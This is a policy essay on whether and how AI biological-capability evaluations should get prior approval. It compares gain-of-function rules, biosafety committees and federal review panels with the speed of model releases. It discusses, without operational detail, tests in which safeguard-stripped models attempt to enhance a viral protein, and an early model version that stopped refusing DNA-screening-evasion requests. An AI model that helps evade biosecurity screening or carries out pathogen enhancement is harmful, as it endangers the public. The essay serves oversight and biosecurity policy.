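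Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) provide a close real example of the design task in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*. They had AI agents use specialised protein-design software on a protein from a virus that infects humans, aiming for a variant with enhanced pathogenic properties that remained stable and functional. They split the work into a planning task and eight steps, such as finding the protein's structure, generating variants and picking the best ones, and ran each model ten times on each task. They worked entirely on computers, and the published paper does not identify the virus, the properties or the scoring method.

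Cai and colleagues tested fifteen models, and seven refused every task, which shows why an evaluator would want a version with the safeguards turned off. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps. They suggest multiplying a model's success rates on the steps to estimate how often it would complete the whole job, which gives slightly under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models.

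A virologist who tried to make a virus more harmful in the laboratory could well be doing DGOF research, which is banned. The agent design task has much the same aim, more so than any other test that stays on a computer. It is still exempt from the ban, because the exemption expressly includes using software to design new forms of agents. Switching off the model's safeguards doesn't affect the exemption, because the policy has no rule about them.

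The exemption doesn't cover the novice trial, because its volunteers handle real organisms. "Harmless" organisms don't automatically fall outside the policy's broad definition of an agent, and ordinary laboratory exercises can produce a listed outcome. For example, scientists routinely give bacteria a gene for antibiotic resistance so that they can identify the cells that have taken up new DNA. Taken literally, this produces a listed outcome because it confers resistance to a useful drug.

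Such a trial falls outside both categories because nothing terrible would happen if a weakened laboratory strain escaped. The organisers might worry more about the finding, since a success could help attackers choose a model. But this hazard would come from what the volunteers learned to do, not from any change to the organism, so it would be odd to call the trial gain-of-function research.

The exemption covers the bacteriophage's genome while it exists only as a file. Once a proposal includes plans to synthesise it, someone has to compare the phage with the policy's definitions. Researchers have already made phages using the Evo models, and those phages are more than 90% similar to certain known ones, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*.

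A phage counts as an agent, and one that infects bacteria its relatives can't infect has an altered host range. Whether the research needs approval then depends on the condition about consequences. A phage that attacks a laboratory strain almost certainly wouldn't cause serious harm, but one that destroyed bacteria on which agriculture depends might.

Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* rightly notes that the phage study doesn't show that AI can design a pandemic virus. But the study exposes a weakness in the wording of the July policy. Most of the seven outcomes involve enhancing, increasing or altering a property that an agent already has. Reviewers can compare a phage with known ones that it closely resembles, but if a model designed a virus with no close relative, it would be hard to say what had been enhanced. The only outcome about creating an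 agent concerns eradicated or extinct ones.

Reviewers could get around this by treating any harmful new organism as an enhancement, as the policy's footnote on mirror organisms does. The 2024 policy was better suited to such cases because it covered the production of new toxins and defined a PEPP by what the pathogen could do "regardless of its progenitor agent".

The policy requires compliance from investigators who receive or apply for federal life-sciences funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that provide them. The company is therefore not covered merely because the policy's definition of a research institution includes corporations. The government "strongly encourages" other institutions to set up equivalent oversight if they do research in the policy's risky categories, and warns that failure to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts.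 The 2024 policy included similar encouragement but no such warning.

That warning might get the attention of an AI company that sells to the government, but only if its test falls into one of those categories. A question benchmark doesn't, no matter who runs it. If a company made and tested an enhanced virus, that work would fall into one, but the government still could not use this policy to stop it. According to a footnote, ending all DGOF research would take new legislation, and an interagency working group is to explore ways to manage privately funded work.

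If the company takes a federal grant for any life-sciences research, even if the grant is unrelated to the test, it must evaluate all its life-sciences work, including privately funded work, and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main funder each year. The same applies if it pays a federally funded university to run the test.

### Attempts to write a better trigger

The July policy no longer relies on lists of microbes, but it still covers only research that involves a microbe. Some researchers want a definition that could apply to an AI model even when no organism is involved. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues describe an AI capability to match each experiment that the 2024 policy singled out. Altering a virus so that it escapes immunity is a familiar kind of dual-use research, so they count the ability to predict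 or generate such variants as a dual-use capability of concern. When they wrote, this was the only capability on their list that researchers had fully achieved and confirmed. Others, such as designing more toxic molecules, had been shown only in computer studies or were still under development.

As in their 2024 article, they put pandemic capabilities first, including those that could cause outbreaks on that scale in animals and plants. A toxin can kill many people but doesn't spread from person to person. They accept that this priority differs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences, but they think the scale of a pandemic justifies it.

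Pannu and colleagues make a strong case against lists of pathogens. Modern biotechnology borrows parts from many organisms, so a dangerous design may not match any name on a list. A list can also make people feel safer than they should about everything left off it. Pannu and colleagues agree that lists remain useful for controlling access to whole organisms. But the name of the pathogen is often irrelevant when assessing a model, because an agent that can operate protein-design software on one virus can probably do so on another.

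In their paper, they tell evaluators what to look for and want the results tied to thresholds and safety measures fixed in advance. They do not propose a rule about which tests need approval, and their guidance would be awkward to use as one. Nearly every safety test worth running is a test for a capability of concern, so nearly all of them would need permission. People trying to find out whether a model is dangerous would then face more paperwork than people who released it without checking.

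Prior review has an obvious purpose when someone may have to make a design produced by a biological model to find out whether it works, because making it could cause an accident. The US government has therefore sought "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which measure the same ability with something safer. Under the July policy, a good proxy should fall outside both categories because an accident with it would have minor consequences.

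The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a one-page briefing for Congress, recommends narrow legislation that would set standards for evaluations and extend federal dual-use research oversight to in silico research and the private sector. The Center considers the risks low now but expects them to rise as AI capabilities grow. Legislation would address the biggest gap in the July policy, since Congress can bind companies that take no federal money.

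Extending oversight to computational work would have meant more reviews under the 2024 system, but under the July system it could mean a ban, because research that deliberately seeks one of the seven outcomes is automatically prohibited if the consequences could be serious. If Congress removed the exemption and the requirement for a biological agent, Cai and colleagues' design task and any version of it run with safeguards off could become ineligible for federal funding. The government would then no longer fund a test that helps it understand the danger. Congress could avoid this by extending review without the ban.

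The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey also want the rules to change. Their Nature article, *Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI*, proposes that DURC policies reflect the risks of recent technologies, including AI, while acknowledging the benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This is useful support from a field that the rules already burden. But agreeing that AI belongs in DURC policy doesn't settle whether reviewers should look at model building, model testing, or only the laboratory work that follows.

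*Virologist Opinions*, a study based on interviews with virologists, warns that poorly designed measures could limit the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce biological risk. Extending the rules with a trigger as broad as "bioinformatics with pathogens" would have this effect.

### Whether anyone can know a capability in advance

One objection to capability definitions is that nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. If a test needs approval only when the model has a dangerous capability, the tester would have to run the test to find out whether it needed approval.

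In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) answer a version of this objection. They propose reviewing a biological AI model before it is built if there are plans to train it on sensitive pathogen data or if it can reasonably be expected to have a capability of concern. They admit that nobody can be certain of a capability beforehand, but developers build many biological models for a particular purpose and should expect to achieve it. For instance, EVEScape was designed to predict which viral mutations would escape the immune system, so its dual-use potential was clear before it existed.

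They compare this with the 2024 policy, which asked virologists to anticipate the results of experiments they hadn't done. The comparison is fair, because nobody can be certain what a virus will do after a change to its genome either, and the oversight system has always relied on informed guesses. Hanke and colleagues nevertheless think the existing laboratory frameworks are unsuitable for biological AI models, because the risks and the ways of reducing them are too different. They want to borrow the idea of early review and write new criteria for it.

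Their answer works less well for general models. Hanke and colleagues accept that the capabilities of a biological foundation model, which has many uses, are harder to foresee, and that dangerous abilities can emerge unintentionally in general-purpose AI. The early version of GPT-6.2 was a surprise because it stopped refusing requests to evade DNA screening, but this was a change in its refusals rather than its skill. The previous model scored within three points of it on the same test, so it was a decent guide to skill. An evaluator could often forecast a model's skill reasonably well from its predecessor, but the forecast would be least reliable when the new model was much better, which is when the test matters most.

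The objection is much weaker if approval depends on what the tester is trying to get the model to do. Before she begins, she knows whether she will remove the safeguards, whether she will ask for a more dangerous virus or a harmless substitute, whether anyone will make the result, and who will see it. She doesn't need to know whether the model will succeed. The July policy already uses this approach for laboratory work, since research that "seeks" a listed outcome can be DGOF even if the experiment fails.

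A trigger based on the task would cover a test in which a model with its safeguards turned off tries to enhance a viral protein, but would exclude most question-answering benchmarks. Like capability definitions, it would cover new designs that aren't on any list. It would also cover tests of weak models that fail at every step, so reviewers would need a quick way to clear those tests.

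## Institutional biosafety committees as a model for approving a test

A trigger based on the task is only useful if somebody reads the plan before the test begins. In biology, the reader is usually an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), a local committee that reviews laboratory work with genetic modification or biological hazards. Universities have run IBCs for about fifty years, so anyone who wants prior approval for AI tests can start from an existing procedure.

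### Where the committees came from

In 1974, soon after biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a group of them publicly asked colleagues to hold off on some of these experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. NIH built its 1976 guidelines on that principle and required the institutions it funded to set up committees to apply them.

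The people at Asilomar were thinking about accidents, such as a modified bacterium escaping down a drain, and largely set aside deliberate misuse. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) still reflect that focus. An IBC has at least five members. According to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009), at least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. Including them makes sense for overseeing accident risks, since neighbours would be among the first harmed by a leak. The other members are mostly scientists and safety staff.

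### How a protocol passes through a committee

The researcher first fills in a form naming the organism, the genes she will add and what she will do with them. In a draft template for committee minutes, NIH (2026) gives the example of a researcher who wants to inject mice with a disabled virus carrying part of a toxin gene. Cells can make the toxin fragment only if they also produce a particular enzyme, so a worker who pricked herself with the needle should not be harmed.

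The committee first looks at the organism's risk group. Group 1 microbes don't make healthy adults ill, while group 4 microbes cause severe disease and usually have no treatment. The committee then assigns a containment level, also from 1 to 4. At level 1 staff work at an ordinary laboratory bench, and at level 4 they work in a sealed laboratory, often in pressurised suits. The two numbers often match, but a procedure that uses needles or creates droplets can justify extra precautions. One sample decision in NIH's template requires level 2 while staff inject the animals and for 72 hours afterwards, then level 1 for housing them.

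Someone usually inspects the laboratory before the committee votes. Under the University of Alabama's *Biological Safety Manual* (2016), the safety office inspects the laboratory and its storage space before the meeting, and the committee receives the inspection record with the written protocol. Members can approve a project, approve it with conditions or postpone the decision until they know more. If they set conditions, NIH wants a formal way to check that they have been met, such as a visit by the safety officer before work begins.

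Committees make most of these decisions alone, but a few also need approval from a higher authority. In an earlier edition of the guidelines, for example, NIH (2002) required its own approval as well as the committee's before researchers could clone the most potent toxins.

NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires institutions to report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report a spill that clearly exposes someone at biosafety level 2, or one that may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4.

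### What NIH proposed in August 2026

NIH wants to replace the guidelines with a policy that would extend committee oversight from genetic modification to all biohazards. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), released on August 19, would add work with toxins, prions and disease-causing bacteria whose genes have not been altered. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered. As now, an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the rules to all its relevant research, whoever pays for it.

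Institutions currently register their committees with NIH and send in updates every year. Under the changes described in NIH (2026), a senior official would instead sign an assurance that the institution will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years, and the institution would keep a current list of committee members on its website.

NIH would let one member or a small group approve low-risk projects on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. Eligible projects include research with well-characterised cell lines and with modified organisms from risk group 1. A committee would still need NIH's permission the first time it wanted to relax containment for an organism in risk group 3 or 4.

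NIH would receive reports of suspected laboratory infections, releases that might endanger the community, all incidents at biosafety levels 3 and 4, and violations such as working without approval. It would also receive reports of level 2 incidents if someone needed treatment specific to the organism. Institutions would handle lesser accidents themselves but would have to post every report online, including those not sent to NIH. Today the public can get incident reports through freedom of information requests.

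NIH (2026) has drafted a compulsory form for these reports. Institutions would have to give a timeline, identify the root cause and describe what they are doing about it, using lay language as far as possible. CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, a summary by a training provider, adds that a proposed centre would analyse incident data.

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and by late November NIH did not appear to have issued a final policy. The new rules would take effect six months after the final policy is issued, so they can't apply before late May 2027. Even then, they would cover only research "in laboratory settings", so an IBC would not have to review an AI test run entirely on a computer.

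### How well the committees work

It is much easier to find out what IBCs are supposed to do than how well they do it. One reason is that for decades institutions only had to show their minutes to people who asked for them. NIH now requires them to post minutes online for meetings held on or after June 1, 2025.

In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, through a laboratory exposure. The law required the university to report the infection to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but it didn't do so until a campaign group requested its records the following year. The agency then stopped the university's research on listed pathogens. The institution as a whole failed, not only its biosafety committee, but the case suggests that a local system can go wrong without anyone outside noticing.

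Some evidence suggests that institutions would apply the same rules differently. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in Reno in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed that year's policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens. Participants supported the policy's goals, but they found key terms undefined and expected institutions to interpret them differently. One said that the people in charge of applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". Participants also complained that the policy gave them more work without funding.

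We can't learn from the workshop how often committees disagree, because the organisers invited people through professional networks and the participants were discussing a policy that hadn't yet taken effect. Researchers could measure disagreement better by sending the same protocol to many committees and counting how often they chose different precautions. The newly public minutes should make a rough version of this possible, particularly if NIH makes every committee use the same template.

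A committee also has to get researchers to comply. Gillum and colleagues cite Basbug and others, who found that high-status principal investigators often resist safety requirements. IBC members who work alongside a famous scientist may find it hard to delay her project, although the members from outside the institution should help a little.

The evidence on expertise and resources is mostly opinion. According to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), the campaign group Biosafety Now told the agency that IBCs should have resources similar to those of other institutional bodies. An AI test would require still broader expertise. In its template, NIH suggests members who know about subjects such as virology, ecology and occupational health, none of which would help someone judge whether a computer is secure or whether a model's refusals will come back after a software update.

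The clearest weakness is that many private firms don't need an IBC. NIH imposes its guidelines as a condition of funding, so a company without NIH money can ignore them unless a local law or a contract says otherwise. NIH has asked commenters how to encourage institutions it doesn't fund to comply voluntarily. Biosafety Now wants the rules to be legally binding on everyone.

A few local governments have already done this. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had an ordinance on recombinant DNA since the 1970s, and it covers private laboratories as well as universities. The largest laboratory trial of AI assistance also took place in Cambridge.

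### An AI test that went through review

The trial with 153 novices is a useful case because it was both an AI test and a biology experiment. Models had already beaten virologists on written questions, but nobody knew whether that would help a beginner do lab work. The trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation Active Site of how much LLMs help novices with biology tasks. The volunteers had at most two weeks of experience with the relevant techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a biosafety level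 2 laboratory.

The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a volunteer completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

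Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

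Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect". I think that's about right for mid-2025 models and unaided beginners, though I wouldn't rely on it for newer models.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio and RAND later analysed the volunteers' transcripts and concluded that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so hands-on skill was not the only barrier. If bad advice contributed to the failures, better models could remove that barrier even if users' laboratory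 skills did not improve.

Three groups reviewed the trial. Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol and its amendments, as it would for any study with human volunteers. Hong and colleagues also thank an institutional biosafety committee in their acknowledgements, but they don't describe what it considered or decided. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on that board.

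The biosafety side of the trial was fairly routine. The organisers chose biologically unconnected tasks so that no volunteer could combine them to make a dangerous organism. The human cells were in risk group 2, and the bacteria and the virus were in risk group 1. Under NIH's August draft, a single IBC member could probably have approved most of this work. But the risk groups and containment levels don't reflect the fact that volunteers were using models without safety classifiers to learn how to make viruses.

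If the organisers had run a software test instead, with no volunteers or organisms, an ethics board would have had little to review and an IBC would have had nothing. Oversight would have fallen almost entirely to the advisory board, which no rule cited in the paper required the organisers to have.

### What a committee would need to see

Suppose the computer scientist who wants an AI agent to redesign a viral protein plans to use an open-weight model and remove its refusals herself. The table outlines the file she might give a committee, alongside the closest item in an IBC's records.

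| Part of the file | What she would write | Nearest IBC item |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What decision the result will inform, and why a harmless protein wouldn't do | Project overview |
| Model | The exact version, how she will remove its refusals, and who will hold the altered copy | Organism and modifications |
| Expected outputs | The most dangerous result she thinks plausible, and how far it goes beyond published work | Risk assessment |
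| Storage | A computer cut off from the internet, a log of who uses it, and a date for deleting the model and its outputs | Containment level |
| Staff | Who can run the model, who can read the outputs, and what training they have had | Training record |
| Stopping rule | The maximum number of runs, the results that would end the test early, and whom she would tell | Conditions of approval |
| Publication plan | What she will publish, share privately or destroy, and who decides if the results surprise her | None |

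Asking about the purpose of a test could simplify the review. If a harmless protein would answer the researcher's question just as well, the committee can ask her to use one, and much of the rest of the file becomes unimportant. IBCs do something similar when they suggest a weakened strain.

If she does need the dangerous version, the altered model deserves as much attention as its outputs. It is the closest thing in the project to a live organism, because anyone with a copy can use it to produce more designs. She might delete every output but leave the altered model on a shared server, where another student could find it.

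A stopping rule matters more for software than for most laboratory work because an agent can run all night without anyone buying more materials. Cai and colleagues ran each model ten times per task in their protein-design study, which is enough for a rough success rate. Ten thousand runs would give a more precise rate but also leave the tester with a large collection of designs. A committee could reasonably ask how precise the rate needs to be and limit the number of runs accordingly.

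It's harder to say which results should end a test early. The computer scientist may not recognise a dangerous design, so she would need to show it to a virologist, and then two people would know about it. Where possible, she should have a program score the designs and delete them unread. She could then stop the test and call the committee if a score is unexpectedly high. Automatic scoring won't work for every task, and a scoring program can be wrong, but it would keep people from seeing most of the outputs.

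NIH's template has no equivalent of the publication plan, because an IBC approves laboratory work and leaves the paper to others. For a software test, the plan may be the most important page. The committee should see it before the test starts, when the computer scientist doesn't yet have an exciting result she wants to share.

### Tools that carry over and tools that don't

Registration, conditions and a recorded vote would transfer fairly easily to AI tests. Delegated review would be especially useful because one member could clear a test that uses public questions on an ordinary commercial model, and the full committee would review only tests that remove safeguards or have dangerous design goals.

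IBCs approve a protocol without reviewing each procedure done under it, then consider amendments when something changes. A committee could similarly approve a standard set of AI tests once and let the evaluators run it on each new model, as long as the storage, staff and publication plan stay the same. The evaluators would come back if they added a new kind of task or if the results went past an agreed limit. Reviewing the tests again for each model could take too long, because an outside group may get access only a few weeks before release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, and a committee might not meet in that time.

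The containment level is much harder to replace. For an IBC, "level 2" means a set of equipment and habits that everyone in the field roughly knows. Somebody could write similar levels for computers, ranging from a password to an isolated machine in a guarded room. However, a biosafety cabinet works because a microbe has to travel through the air or on someone's hands. A person can photograph a screen or remember an idea, and no machine will stop that. The levels would still help against theft and carelessness, but they would give less protection than people expect from a laboratory level.

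Inspection has a related problem. A safety officer can check that a computer is offline and that the access log looks right, but she can't confirm that nobody has made a copy. She could probably catch a careless team, but not a dishonest one.

Incident reports would work well for AI tests, apart from the rule about posting them publicly. NIH's draft form includes categories such as failure to follow approved conditions, which would cover a tester who moved outputs to a personal laptop. The sections on root causes and corrective action would apply too. But if a tester accidentally discovered an easy way around a model's safeguards, a detailed public report would show others how to do it. NIH would let institutions remove information that directly compromises institutional or national security. A committee for AI tests would need a broader exception, perhaps with a full report to the developer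 and a short one for the public.

It's also unclear who should take the seats that IBCs reserve for the local community. A leaked file would put people on the other side of the world at as much risk as those across the street. Outside members might still be worth having because they don't depend on the institution for their jobs, but they couldn't claim to represent the people in danger.

A university could assign review of AI biological capability tests to the institutional review entity that the July 2026 policy requires for potential dangerous gain-of-function research, rather than to its institutional biosafety committee. That entity already has to consider misuse, and might need to add only a computer security specialist and someone who understands the models.

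### Stanford's experiment with conditional grants

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is closer to what AI research needs. It began with a grant programme for AI research, and applicants could not receive funding until they completed the review. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe the first year in *Ethics and society review*.

Applicants wrote a short statement about the harm their research might do to society and how they would reduce it. Faculty members from different disciplines read the statements as a panel, and if they weren't satisfied with one, they discussed it with the researchers until the plan was better. Ethics boards and IBCs wouldn't normally have reviewed this kind of harm, because ethics boards concentrate on the people who take part in a study and IBCs on biological materials.

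All the researchers who answered a survey afterwards were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58% felt that it had influenced the design of their research. The survey was small, so the true figure for influence could plausibly be between 37% and 77%. The researchers were also rating a process they had just been through to get money from their own university. Still, people don't usually welcome more compulsory review, so their willingness suggests that the panel didn't hinder their work much.

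The survey is evidence that a university can make AI researchers write down the risks of a project before it pays them, and that they will tolerate the requirement. None of this shows whether the review prevented any harm, which would be very hard to measure.

The panel often raised dual use, along with harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. For an ordinary AI project, pointing out a possible misuse may be the most valuable part of the process. The computer scientist with the viral protein doesn't need that, because possible misuse is the reason for her test. A committee would help her more by asking where she was keeping the altered model and checking six months later whether she had deleted it.

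## Central federal review of the most dangerous projects, and its speed

A few pathogen experiments could harm people far beyond the university that approved them. Since 2017 the US government has therefore had a central review for the most dangerous proposals, in addition to local review. An AI test that produced a workable design for a pandemic virus could do equally widespread harm, so there is a case for reviewing some AI tests centrally too. The main difficulty is that AI models change much faster than federal panels work.

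### The 2017 review

Under the 2017 framework, an agency considering a grant had to decide whether the project was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency referred the proposal to a group of HHS officials coordinated by ASPR, the department's preparedness office. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the framework, lists the group's eight criteria, which include whether the pathogen could plausibly cause a human pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. The group then made a recommendation, which the funding agency could reject.

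The framework exempted surveillance, vaccine production and pathogens found in nature. It also covered only research funded by HHS. The White House had recommended similar reviews for other departments, but only HHS set one up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025).

HHS lists four projects that went through the review. Two were studies of bird flu transmission that had passed peer review in 2013 and then lost funding for the relevant experiments in the 2014 pause. NIH referred them in 2018. The review group accepted both with changes meant to raise the benefits and lower the risks, and it found no safer method would work as well. NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, released the money in 2019.

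The group found the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two projects unacceptable as proposed. One was a large influenza programme referred in 2019, and NIH funded only the parts that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. The other, a 2024 proposal that consisted mainly of such work, received no funding. None of the four projects went ahead exactly as proposed.

The two accounts of the 2019 proposal agree that NIH didn't pay for the dangerous part, but they disagree about who stopped it. GAO reported that the group found the proposal acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't need enhanced pathogens. The group's assessment of the proposal would settle the disagreement, but HHS did not publish such assessments.

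HHS gives only the year of each referral, so the reviews could have taken anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. The bird flu experiments went without funding from the pause until 2019, but most of that delay came before the referral.

### What the 2023 reports found

GAO's main criticism was that the group could review only what a funding agency sent it, and agencies had no standard for deciding what to send. One expert told the auditors that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in the criteria could mean more likely than not to some readers and certain to others. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion, which suggests it thought they left some room for doubt.

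A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance shows how much could depend on the definition. The grant funded research on the risk that SARS-like bat viruses would start to infect people. NIH officials told GAO that it fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that these new viruses could infect humans, so they weren't potential pandemic pathogens. The officials also didn't expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to people. NIH relied on its ordinary grant oversight instead, and later added a condition that the researchers stop if their modified viruses grew too well.

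The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity was asked in February 2022 to evaluate the rules on enhanced pathogens and on DURC. Its report, NSABB (2023), recommended central review for work that could turn any pathogen into a likely pandemic threat, no matter which pathogen the work started with. It also recommended ending the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine production. The 2024 policy followed the board in defining a PEPP without regard to the starting pathogen.

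GAO also objected to the secrecy. HHS would not publish the group's membership or explain how it applied the criteria, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the reviewers had the right expertise. HHS had a serious reason to withhold names, since people had threatened staff they associated with gain-of-function research, but it could have described the reviewers' qualifications without naming them. The Congressional Research Service adds that HHS never released the number of projects that agencies referred and then withdrew. That number matters because a researcher who expects a refusal may drop the dangerous part before anyone rules on it.

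HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations on these points. It had not carried them out by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). That audit found that HHS agencies were already reporting the results of their DURC reviews, and the precautions researchers took, to the White House but not to the public.

### The ITPRB

The July 2026 policy addresses several of these complaints. The ITPRB must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would compromise security or trade secrets. The report need not count withdrawn proposals, so it could still be incomplete.

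The power to audit up to 25% of negative attestations addresses the referral problem, because a researcher who wrongly answers "neither" can no longer assume that the central reviewers will never see her project. But 25% is a ceiling, and under the policy the body "may" carry out audits but does not have to. Every applicant for federal life-sciences money must make an attestation, so checking close to a quarter of them would take a large staff.

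The U.S. Government wants the review body to have members from more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not on the list, although the body can add other fields. Intelligence and defence agencies will also be able to share what they know about a proposal.

The term "independent third-party" overstates the body's independence, because the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it. The policy also doesn't define a conflict of interest. A strict definition would exclude virologists who might one day submit their own proposals, and they understand the experiments best.

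The 90-day target starts when the body receives the full review materials, so it excludes the time the researcher spends preparing them. For urgent projects, the ITPRB must have a procedure that takes 30 days or less. After consulting two senior White House officials, the head of a research agency or their representative can request this procedure if the project responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. The potential benefits must also exceed the potential risks, which is an odd condition because the review itself is supposed to weigh them.

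In late November 2026, more than a month after the deadline for creating it, it was still unclear whether the ITPRB existed or who its members were.

### The board proposed in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would create a stronger reviewer, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters introduced the bill in March 2025, and a committee sent it to the full Senate without changes that September.

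The board would be an independent agency with nine members appointed by the president: an executive director who is a distinguished life scientist, five other life scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert. Anyone who had been a federal employee in the previous three years would be ineligible. Members would have to disclose any role in high-risk research, and the government's ethics office would decide whether it was a conflict of interest. The board could then exclude the member from a decision or remove them from the board.

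The board's decisions would bind the funding agencies, unlike the ITPRB's recommendations. Within 120 days of hearing about a high-risk project, the members would decide by majority vote whether the agency could fund it, and would set the minimum safety and security measures. Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before making any life-sciences award, and the board could review a project that nobody had referred. This is a better solution to the referral problem than random audits, though a staff of at most 25 would have to handle a great many notifications.

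The bill repeats the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which caused a lot of trouble in the 2017 framework. But it gives the board the final say on what the definitions mean, so agencies would at least use the same interpretation.

For AI tests, the most interesting difference is that the bill's definitions do not exempt computational work. They count bioinformatics as life-sciences research, treat dangerous information as a possible harm, and include synthetic pathogens. A federally funded test in which a model redesigned a listed virus might therefore need the board's approval, though the board would have to decide whether a sequence on a computer "involves" a pathogen. A company testing its model with its own money would remain outside the board's authority.

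The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill would add the board as an extra level of review, and asks whether the board could replace the departmental review instead. If the ITPRB kept its role and the two bodies reviewed a proposal one after the other, it could spend 210 days in central review.

### Ninety days against seven weeks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its index of general model capability changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median leader lasted about seven weeks. On average, the lead changed about every 52 days. The table compares that pace with the time allowed for each kind of review.

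| Review | Days allowed | Length compared with the median lead | Changes of leader to expect meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITPRB, expedited | 30 | 0.6 times | 0.6 |
| ITPRB, ordinary | 90 | 1.8 times | 1.7 |
| Proposed board | 120 | 2.4 times | 2.3 |

If an evaluator applied for permission on the day a new model took the lead, an ordinary ITPRB review would usually end after another model had overtaken it. An expedited review would usually end while the model still led, with about 19 days left in the median case.

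A test still has some value after another model overtakes the one tested, because people keep using the previous best model and the new leader may be only slightly better. Epoch's index also measures general ability, so a change in the top-ranked model may mean little for biology.

The time before release is a harder limit. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the public did. If it had applied for a 30-day review on the day it got access, approval would have come on November 25, eight days after the launch. A 90-day review would have lasted until January 24, 2027. SecureBio found that an early version had mostly stopped refusing screening-evasion requests. Under either review, it would have found this too late for OpenAI to fix the problem before release, unless OpenAI had delayed the launch.

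Slow review of an AI test can add to the risk it is meant to reduce, because the developer may release the model while a panel is still deciding, and everyone will know less about what it can do. Delay is less dangerous in most pathogen research, where the enhanced virus doesn't exist while a panel considers whether to let someone make it.

### Approving a program instead of a run

All of this assumes a separate review for every test of every model. A central panel, like a local committee, could instead give standing approval to a program of tests. At the pace Epoch reports, the leading model would change about seven times during a one-year approval. The 90-day review would hardly matter if the evaluator applied well before the first model arrived.

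A panel could clear most of a company's biological tests and hold back one or two. The influenza program referred in 2019 is a rough precedent, because NIH funded it without the enhanced-pathogen work.

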